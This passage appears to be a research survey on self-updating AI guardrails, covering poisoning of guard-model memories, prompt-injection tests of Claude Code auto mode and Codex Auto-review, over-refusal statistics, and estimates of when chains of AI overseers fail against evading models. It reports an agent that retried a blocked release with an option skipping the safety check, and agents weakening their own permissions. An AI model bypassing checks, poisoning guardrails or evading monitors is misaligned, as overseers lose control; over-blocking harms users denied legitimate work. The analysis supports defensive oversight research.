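Write gates can also approve notes that they should reject. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) studied a gate for the notes that coding agents save for later use. Human reviewers examined 133 candidate notes and found none safe to save automatically. They rejected all 11 that the gate had approved, for example because the notes were boilerplate or copies of files. These notes were not safety rules, but the result is a reason not to trust a gate that nobody has compared with human judgement.

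### Storing the exception with the rule

Membrane is a guardrail by researchers at the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *MEMBRANE*). Each entry in its memory describes when to block a request and which similar but harmless requests to allow. For example, an entry about people who use a fictional story to ask for weapon instructions has an exception for questions about safety procedures.

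Unlike SED, Membrane learns from wrongly refused requests as well as from missed attacks. After either kind of mistake, it can revise or delete the entry that caused it. On the AgentHarm tasks, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of harmless requests, while the guardrails Choi and colleagues compared it with refused 27% to 85%.

The exceptions reduce protection somewhat. When Choi and colleagues removed the paired conditions, false refusals on AgentHarm rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, but the attack success rate fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. Even with exceptions, Membrane's false refusal rate rose as it learned in 11 of 12 tests on an attack it had not seen before. In the test with the largest change, false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0% while the attack success rate fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. Companies should expect this trade-off, though many would accept it.

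Choi and colleagues also tested poisoned entries meant to make Membrane refuse harmless requests:

| Poisoning, at a rate of 20% | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8% |
| Through the normal learning process | 15.4% |
| Written directly into the memory | 32.1% |
| Written directly, with little weight for unvetted entries | 10.8% |

When they instead tried to make Membrane allow harmful requests, the attack success rate never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% before the poisoning. Poisoning therefore mainly caused over-blocking, as it did with SED. Choi and colleagues point out that the guard model treats retrieved entries as background information and makes its own decision. That explains why false exceptions had little effect, but not why false prohibitions worked. Perhaps the model is easier to push towards refusing than allowing.

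### Giving less weight to untrusted entries

The last row of the table shows the effect of *provenance weighting*, which gives an entry more or less influence depending on where it came from. Membrane ranks its entries by

score = similarity to the request × weight

Vetted entries have a weight of 1 and unvetted entries a weight of 0.1. On Membrane's similarity scale, a perfect match with the request gets 1, and an entry unrelated in meaning still gets about 0.5. An unvetted entry can therefore score at most 0.1, less than a vetted entry on an unrelated subject. In practice, the lower weight excludes unvetted entries, and Membrane never retrieved one in the tests.

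The method protects against someone who can write to the memory directly. It would not have stopped the poisoning in the second row, because entries that come through the normal learning process get full weight. This kind of weighting would not stop Noor and Jiang's attack on SED either, because that attack also goes through the normal learning process.

A stricter version could give little weight to any rule based on outside material until a person has checked it. But nearly everything a defence can learn about prompt injection comes from outside material, so it would learn only as fast as people could review its rules. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise notes that stronger penalties for untrusted sources can restore accuracy but can also exclude legitimate evidence.

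*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes an intermediate option for handling untrusted entries in an agent's memory. Such an entry cannot start an action by itself. If a request would use one, the agent shows the user where the information came from and asks for confirmation. SED could treat new rules similarly, so that an unreviewed rule about membership changes would make the agent ask "Did you request this?" instead of refusing. Many of the failed tasks in Noor and Jiang's experiment would then have gone ahead after one click from the user. The protection would depend on users reading the question, and *Ask, Forget, Repair* simply assumes that they wrongly approve one planted value in ten.

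### Waiting for more evidence

SED applies a rule after a single harmful episode. LiSA, a system by researchers at Google and Seoul National University, uses a broad rule only once enough evidence supports it. Its guardrail learns from users' reports of its mistakes, including actions it wrongly refused. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, count the reports that support each broad rule, *s*, and those that contradict it, *c*, and define

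confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy of the rule is, given the reports so far. If δ is 10%, there is a 90% probability that the rule's true accuracy is higher than the confidence value. If no reports contradict the rule, one supporting report gives a confidence of 0.32, six give 0.72 and twenty give 0.90. The percentage of supporting reports would be 100% in all three cases. One contradicting report lowers the confidence of a rule with six supporting reports from 0.72 to 0.59.

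When similar cases have different correct answers, LiSA also writes narrower rules. For instance, it might distinguish colleagues sharing a schedule from colleagues sharing a client's insurance details. These rules take effect without the confidence test.

Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three benchmarks. They measured an F1 score averaged over allowing and refusing, so both over-blocking and missed harm lower it. The original guardrail scored 0.818, and LiSA raised this to 0.962. When they reversed 20% of the reports at random, LiSA still scored 0.917, while a version without the confidence test scored 0.854. With accurate reports, the test made almost no difference to the average, and the narrow rules accounted for more of the improvement.

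A threshold of 0.7 would stop a broad rule based on one poisoned episode. It would also delay a correct rule until the sixth report, so a new attack might succeed several times first. LiSA allows different thresholds for refusing and allowing, so a company can choose which mistake it would rather risk. The test is weaker against deliberate manipulation than against random errors, because an attacker who can submit reports can submit six that agree.

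### Rules written after incidents

AIR (Agent Incident Response) checks a list of incident descriptions after each of an agent's actions. If one applies, the agent undoes the damage where it can and ends the task. A language model then writes a rule to block similar plans in future.

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, ran the same set of risky tasks three times and let AIR add or revise rules after each incident:

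| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser agent | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A few rules prevented dozens of incidents, so they generalise beyond single cases. But the experiment included only risky tasks, and a rule that blocked every plan would also have reduced the incidents to zero. Xiao and colleagues separately tested 85 safe tasks, and AIR reported no false incidents. That test covered the incident descriptions rather than the learned rules, so it does not show how much harmless work the rules block.

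One of the paper's own examples suggests that the risk is real. An agent copied a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder, and the defence then learned a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The rule does not require the file to be sensitive, so it would also block copying a harmless list of time zones.

Xiao and colleagues found a related problem when a model wrote the incident descriptions. Some were too narrow, such as one that covered only a metal fork in a microwave. Others, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", were so vague that they made false alarms more likely. The researchers recommend that people check and correct such descriptions.

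### Removing a bad rule

Deleting a bad rule from SED takes seconds because the rules are ordinary text. Removing its influence is harder, because SED's organiser may have already merged the rule with a good one or used it to write a more general one, and deleting the original would leave those rules in place.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) measured a similar problem in agents' memories. When agents could still retrieve a withdrawn record, they acted unsafely in 44% of 810 decisions. A filter that hid the record reduced the rate to zero. But if an agent had already written its own notes based on the record, later agents acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of cases, because the filter did not cover the notes.

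The design in *Ask, Forget, Repair* removes everything a withdrawn source has influenced, which requires tracking that influence from the start. Such repairs have had little testing so far. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found much more work on blocking bad entries than on repairing what those entries had affected.

SED keeps a record of each harmful episode, so its owner could delete the misleading episode and generate the rules again from the rest. For the HarmBench library, that would mean reprocessing at most 17 episodes. But someone would first have to identify the misleading episode, and the record of successful attacks would not help with that.

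### Why over-blocking is a safety failure

Choi and colleagues call over-refusal "the mirrored harm" because a guardrail that blocks too much denies service to the people it should protect. Over-refusal can also be unsafe as well as inconvenient, since the blocked work can be important for safety. For example, a rule against all membership changes could stop an administrator from removing a former employee from a private channel.

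Over-blocking may also lead people to abandon the defence. If an agent refuses most invitations, its users may do the work by hand, move to an unprotected agent or switch the defence off. In Noor and Jiang's experiment, switching SED off would have exposed the agent again to the injection that had succeeded in all six attempts without it. An attacker could use one attack to make the defence over-block, wait for someone to remove it, and then try another. Neither Noor and Jiang nor Choi and colleagues studied how users respond to false refusals, so this is an argument and not a finding.

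A company can easily measure the loss of useful work by running a fixed set of ordinary requests, such as inviting a colleague or sending a file to the accountants, every time the defence adds a rule. The rule in Noor and Jiang's experiment would have failed this test immediately.

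## Coding agents, automated approval and who may change the permission settings

People may switch off a defence that blocks too much, and coding agents offer some evidence of how often this happens. A *coding agent*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. A single command can delete a database or publish a password, so both products can ask the developer before doing anything risky. Many developers have stopped reading these questions carefully or have written rules to avoid them. In 2026 both companies began letting an AI model answer the questions instead, and Claude Code can also help write its own rules.

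### Rules, prompts and settings that users cannot change

Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of permission rule in Claude Code. A *deny rule* blocks an action, an *ask rule* makes Claude Code request approval, and an *allow rule* lets the action go ahead without approval. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first one that matches. For example, if a deny rule covers every command for Amazon's cloud, an allow rule for listing the files stored there has no effect. When no rule matches, Claude Code in manual mode can read the project's files but asks the developer for approval before most commands and edits.

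Besides yes and no, the permission prompt usually offers "Yes, and don't ask again". For a file edit, this permission lasts until the session ends, but for a command Anthropic makes it permanent within the project. A developer who chooses this option for a command changes the safety configuration with one click, perhaps while thinking only about that command.

The program around the language model enforces these rules. An instruction such as "never publish this code" affects what the model tries to do, but only a rule can block the attempt. Rules compare the text of a command, and the same command can often be written in several ways, so a rule can miss some of them. For firmer protection, Anthropic recommends a *sandbox*, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach.

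Administrators can add *managed settings*, which take priority over a developer's own. If managed settings deny a tool, no other settings file can allow it. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes a similar arrangement for its own staff. Administrators require Codex to run in a sandbox, and staff cannot override this requirement. Other rules let Codex run common read-only commands outside the sandbox without approval.

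Claude Code applies the allow rules that come with someone else's project only after the developer has seen them listed and agreed to trust the folder. It applies the project's deny and ask rules without this agreement, since they can only restrict the agent.

### An allowlist that the agent writes for itself

Claude Code's command `/fewer-permission-prompts` makes the agent the configuring system for its own guardrail. According to Anthropic's *Commands*, it scans records of past sessions for common read-only commands and tool calls, then adds a prioritised list of allow rules to the project's settings. Masaoka (2026), in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, tried it and described the steps:

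1. Claude reads up to 50 recent sessions, including those from other projects.
2. It counts how often the agent used each command or outside tool.
3. It removes anything that changes files or other data, anything that could run arbitrary code, and anything Claude Code already allows.
4. It lists up to 20 of the remaining items that occurred at least three times, with the most frequent first.
5. It merges them into the project's settings file.

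Masaoka's sessions contained 565 shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) and 52 calls to outside tools. These led to only four new rules, all for looking up technical documentation. Claude left out file searches because they were already automatic, and the programming language Python because permission to run it would allow any program to run. It also rejected commands that create folders or delete files.

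This filter is strict, but Anthropic classes the command as a "skill", meaning a prompt given to Claude. The filter therefore consists of instructions to a language model and may not always work the same way. Models that write access rules often permit too much. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises results from the *AuthBench* benchmark, which show that leading models can grant access a task doesn't need while withholding access it does.

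It is less clear whether a person confirms the new rules. Anthropic's entry for the command doesn't mention confirmation, whereas its entry for `/doctor`, which repairs a faulty setup, says Claude applies fixes only after the user confirms. Claude Code does protect its settings folder, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* says no allow rule in a settings file can approve a change to that folder in advance. In manual mode, the developer should therefore see a prompt when Claude tries to save the list. In auto mode, an AI classifier decides whether to allow the change, so the rules could take effect without anyone reading them.

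The new rules go into a file that teams can share, so one developer's habits can become a whole team's settings. Removing a rule is easy, because Claude Code can list every rule and the file it came from.

The count of past uses indicates how many interruptions a rule would save, not how much harm the action could do, so any safety comes from the filter in step 3. Even read-only actions carry some risk, because a query to an outside documentation service can contain confidential text and the answer can contain a prompt injection. An outsider whose text the agent reads could also, in principle, get the agent to use a tool three times, which is enough to make that tool a candidate.

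### How carefully people approve

A tool that learned from approvals instead of counts would have another problem, because users may stop paying attention after many similar prompts, which is called *approval fatigue*. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections are probably about what to build and not about safety, but they show that people do read some requests.

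Anthropic measured approval fatigue with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a special test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

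Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers were with code that didn't matter to them, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary work. Fatigue is the most likely reason for the decline during a session, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who had been clicking fastest. Low stakes don't explain the decline, since the stakes stayed the same.

The result shows how little an approval reveals about a command. Suppose people approve every safe command and 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the command is safe by

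1 / 0.864 ≈ 1.16

The approval would raise odds of 99 to 1 to about 115 to 1. Ten approvals would multiply the odds by about 4, but only if the developer considered the command afresh each time. A system that allowed whatever people approve most often would mainly be selecting the most frequent prompts.

People who write their own rules are not especially careful either. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

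*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One person had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without the usual restrictions. Such rules may remain because people add them for a short-lived purpose and then forget them, according to Apache Magpie, a software framework that checks agents' allowlists.

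Masaoka's four narrow rules look cautious by comparison. They came from a single trial, but the result suggests that an AI-written allowlist with a good filter could be safer than the one many developers would write.

### Auto mode

Anthropic's main response to approval fatigue was auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the human approver. Anthropic launched it on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's launch announcement, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode has since become the default starting mode for interactive terminal sessions.

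Claude Code first applies the developer's rules, then lets through most read-only actions and edits inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which is itself a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

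The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps most injected instructions away from it. But the classifier also lacks context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. When Anthropic included the missing material, the classifier got worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request.

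Anthropic wrote a fixed template that tells the classifier how to work out what an action really does and whether the user authorised it. Users can change four lists inserted into that template, which Anthropic calls by these names:

- `environment` describes the code repositories, internet domains and storage that the classifier should trust.
- `hard_deny` contains actions that the classifier must block even if the user asks for them. The default entry forbids sending sensitive data to outsiders.
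- `soft_deny` contains risky actions that a specific request from the user can authorise, such as overwriting a project's shared history.
- `allow` contains exceptions to the soft denials.

Users can change even the hard denials by replacing the whole list, which removes the default rule. An organisation's entries are safer, because developers cannot delete them. But a developer can add an exception that overrides the organisation's soft denials, so Anthropic recommends putting ordinary deny rules in the managed settings for anything that must never happen.

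Claude Code does not read these four lists from files inside a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own exceptions. The classifier does read the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, so anyone who can edit that file still has some influence over the classifier.

### When Claude drafts the classifier's settings

Claude can also draft these lists through the `/auto-mode-setup` command. It reads the project's files and the names of the servers, storage areas and commands in the agent's recent activity. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft, and can edit individual entries only afterwards. A user may well accept a draft with one doubtful entry if the other nine are sensible.

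Claude Code offers to run this setup after auto mode has blocked several actions and the user has not yet described the environment. The timing is reasonable, because repeated blocks often mean that the classifier lacks information about which servers belong to the company. But nothing comparable prompts the setup when the classifier has allowed too much. And if a prompt injection had made the agent contact an attacker's server, that server's name would be among the evidence for the draft.

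Another command has an AI model review a user's custom entries. Anthropic says the review finds entries that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to block harmless work. An entry that is clear but far too permissive fits none of these categories.

### Why auto mode sets aside broad allow rules

Allow rules take effect before the classifier runs, so an action that matches one normally skips the classifier. A rule that permits every Python command could let the agent run any Python program without checks, including the commands most capable of damage. Claude Code therefore suspends such rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it. The Chinese coding agent Qwen Code does the same, according to its *Auto Mode* documentation.

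Narrow rules, such as one that permits a project's standard tests, stay in effect. They can still let through a harmful command if the rule allows an option its writer did not anticipate. A user can address this by sending every shell command to the classifier, which delays each command. Anthropic also acknowledges that its list of broad rules will never be complete.

### What the tests of auto mode measured

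Anthropic tested the original classifier on ordinary commands from its employees, on real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and on artificial attempts to steal data:

| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Artificial data thefts missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

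The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through, much as a looser threshold would. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses out of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Each of the 52 actions was either refused by an employee or flagged by someone later, so the test leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

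In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history to do so. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches of code. As its title indicates, checkers do better when given an explicit statement of what the user has authorised.

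Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers had little at stake, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap. Auto mode also did not get worse as sessions grew longer.

But the planted commands were clearly dangerous and had replaced the agent's real requests, so the experiment hardly tested the classifier's main weakness, which is judging actions that are related to the user's request but go beyond it. The experiment also compared auto mode with people who had little reason to be careful. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

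A study of real sessions provides some support. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of task. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common serious harm is overall.

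Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, tested the classifier on deliberate attacks by inserting artificial ones into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

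### OpenAI's Auto-review

In OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate AI agent judges its requests to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays unchanged.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. The sandbox has an advantage over a classifier because its limits don't depend on anyone's judgement, but the reviewer never checks harmful actions that stay within those limits.

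The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had already approved. This shows that it rarely interrupts people, but people approve requests so readily that its agreement with them is weak evidence that the requests were safe. It caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which the reviewer could be misled, and warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

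Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer reads results from the agent's tools and can look up missing facts. It can therefore check whether a job belongs to the user, but it is also more exposed to injected instructions. In Trajectory Labs' test, which Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. OpenAI released a new version shortly afterwards, so the current rate may differ.

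When too many harmless requests need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox with a few narrow rules instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. It also suggests asking Codex to analyse past reviews before changing permissions. The user makes the change, but the evidence for it comes from the agent that would gain the extra permissions.

### Keeping an agent away from its own settings

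Auto mode's default rules forbid the agent from changing its own permission settings. Such a change would affect every later action, but it may look harmless to an approver who judges one action at a time, because adding a line to a settings file does no damage by itself.

An agent can try to weaken its restrictions without any hostile intent. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent built to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. In an incident at Anthropic, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

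Protecting only the main settings file would not be enough. Claude Code also protects the stored copy of an organisation's settings and the folder for extensions that Claude writes, since some extensions can approve actions. The default rules forbid the agent from starting another agent without approval checks and from altering the records of past sessions. `/fewer-permission-prompts` reads those records, so an agent that could rewrite them could influence its own future allowlist.

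The rule against changing permissions is a soft denial, which a user can override with a specific request. Some flexibility is necessary because commands that help with configuration have to write to the settings. But the classifier must then judge whether the user's words cover the action, which is its hardest task. If a user complains about constant prompts, the classifier might treat the complaint as permission for a broad allow rule.

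A stricter setting stops Claude's file-editing tools from changing settings files in any mode, and in a restricted session the classifier cannot approve changes to protected files. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the agent can write to the settings folder without approval unless such a setting is on. Administrators can disable that mode in the managed settings, and developers cannot turn it back on.

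## Chains of AI overseers: who checks the system that sets the controls

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves commands in place of a person, but someone still has to find out whether it approves the right ones. The same problem arises if the company with the email agent uses a second AI system to approve each change that its configuring system makes to the guardrail. The second system has its own prompt and thresholds, and a mistake in them could let bad changes through. A third system could check the second, but its settings could also contain mistakes.

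This is a *regress argument*. If only AI systems do the checking, each new checker needs another. The chain can end with something other than an AI system, such as a person, a fixed limit or a mathematical proof. Two systems can also check each other, or the company can leave the last system unchecked. Human organisations face the same regress with managers and auditors, and many work tolerably well, so the argument does not prove that AI oversight must fail. But it means that a new overseer helps only if it is more reliable, or easier to check, than the system below it. ENTRUST's controller was easier to check because it was small enough to verify completely. A language model that reviews another language model usually lacks this advantage.

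Researchers first proposed chains of this kind to train AI systems that people could not supervise directly. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed *iterated amplification*, which builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). The same year, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which trains models to predict what people prefer and uses them to give feedback to other models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended result as a series of increasingly capable reward models that help train increasingly powerful systems.

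### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would work. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to evade it. Language models played four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to identify a secret killer among them (the Houdini).
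- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge (the Guard) picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program. The program must still pass its tests but give a wrong result on an input that the Houdini chooses. The Guard has to notice the flaw.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

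Backdoor Code most closely resembles safety configuration, because a harmful change to a guardrail could also pass ordinary tests and fail only on inputs an attacker knows about.

Engels and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model had a rating for each role in each game, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general capability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, but only because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no better at getting past the Guard.

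In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances for the separate steps. For a target 400 points more capable than the first Guard, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

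| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than the others, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Nobody ran these chains. The estimates come from lines fitted to single games, and the general ratings of the models in those games span only 274 points, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won no more than about half their games against the weakest Guards, which makes the 10% estimate look especially dependent on the fitted lines. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The percentages are therefore weak predictions about current systems. The calculation behind them is more useful because it shows what success depends on.

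### Why extra steps stop helping

Suppose that each point of general capability adds one point of skill in both roles. Suppose also that overseeing is easier than evading, so an overseer has a built-in advantage of 400 points over an equally capable opponent. If the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the gap and the advantage cancel out, and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the gap at each is only 200 points, so the overseer is 200 points ahead each time:

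1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

Both steps succeed with a probability of 0.76² ≈ 0.58.

| Steps | Each step, advantage of 400 | Whole chain, advantage of 400 | Whole chain, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 2% |

Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but each step is another chance to fail. The second step is worth adding because it raises the success rate per step from 50% to 76%. A third raises it only to 82%, and it would have to reach 83% for three steps to succeed as often as two. However small the gaps become, an overseer with this advantage still loses to an equal opponent about one time in 11. A chain of ten steps would succeed only 31% of the time.

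If overseers have no built-in advantage, they lose to equal opponents half the time, so every extra step makes the chain less likely to succeed. With an 800-point advantage, one step succeeds 91% of the time, and adding a second raises that only to 94%. A company would therefore probably gain more from making changes to its guardrail easier to check than from adding another AI reviewer. For instance, it could let the configuring system move only one threshold.

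### When overseers share blind spots

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that they fail independently. Engels and colleagues point out that real steps may depend on each other, which could make the errors worse or better. One failure is enough to break a nested chain, so the chain fails less often when failures coincide. Two steps that each succeed 76% of the time both succeed 58% of the time if independent, and 76% of the time if they always fail together. But a small flaw that the first check leaves in place could make the second check harder.

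Shared failures do much more harm when several overseers examine the same change and any of them can stop it. If two overseers each miss 24% of bad changes and their errors are independent, about 6% of bad changes get past both. If their blind spots are identical, 24% get past both, and the second overseer adds nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two overseers wrongly accept bad items at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both accept is

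p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both accept 0.5% of bad items if their errors are independent and up to 5% if they overlap completely. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 freely available models judge true and false statements, and the correlation between two models' answers averaged about 0.25. At that correlation, the two overseers would both accept 2.1% of bad items, about four times the independent figure.

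Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, and the last four judges added almost nothing. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

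Choosing overseers from different developers is an obvious remedy, but the benefit seems to be small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. Gorbett and colleagues, who read the models' judgements from their internal activity, also found that errors were less correlated in pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was 8.9% for these pairs, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% for pairs from the same family, depending on the method.

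*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five small, weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of the three leading models from different companies.

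Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which was true. If two models each accept both statements, both must have made a mistake. A company could likewise ask its reviewers whether a proposed change tightens a guardrail and, separately, whether it loosens it. But this would not catch reviewers who are consistently wrong. In Abdulkadir's study, the "strict" mode blocked less than the "mild" one, so two reviewers who trusted the names would give the same wrong answer without contradicting themselves.

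### Critiques of critiques

Long chains of overseers have the best chance of working if each level has an easier job than the one below. Checking a proof is often easier than writing it, and checking someone's criticism of the proof may be easier still, because the critic has already pointed to the important step.

Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, people who answered alone were right 66% of the time. Those who compared two earlier answers were right 83% of the time, those who also compared two critiques reached 91%, and those one level further up reached 94%. Part of this gain came from using more people. A vote among seven separate answers, which takes about as much work as the full chain, reached 86%. The chain still did 8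 points better, so the critiques themselves seem to have helped.

People could also use critiques to oversee a model that outperformed them. On harder mathematics, participants alone scored 44% and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. Participants who read two of the model's answers scored 69%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70%. With another level of critique, participants scored 66%, though this drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

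The results were much weaker when AI systems did all the critiquing. In most cases, the higher levels hardly improved on the first answers. When both inputs to a critique were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer only 1% to 2% of the time at every level. Gemma 2 9B did so 14% of the time at the first level and 3% at the third. These are small, old models, and current ones may recover more often. But the result suggests how a shared mistake can pass through a chain of overseers and appear well reviewed.

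Putting a person at the end of the chain does not reliably solve this. Recchia and colleagues asked people to judge answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In one study, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. In another, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the system was wrong but gave no overall advantage. A reviewer of safety settings might similarly benefit from reading the case against a proposed change before approving it.

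### A caution setting that tunes itself

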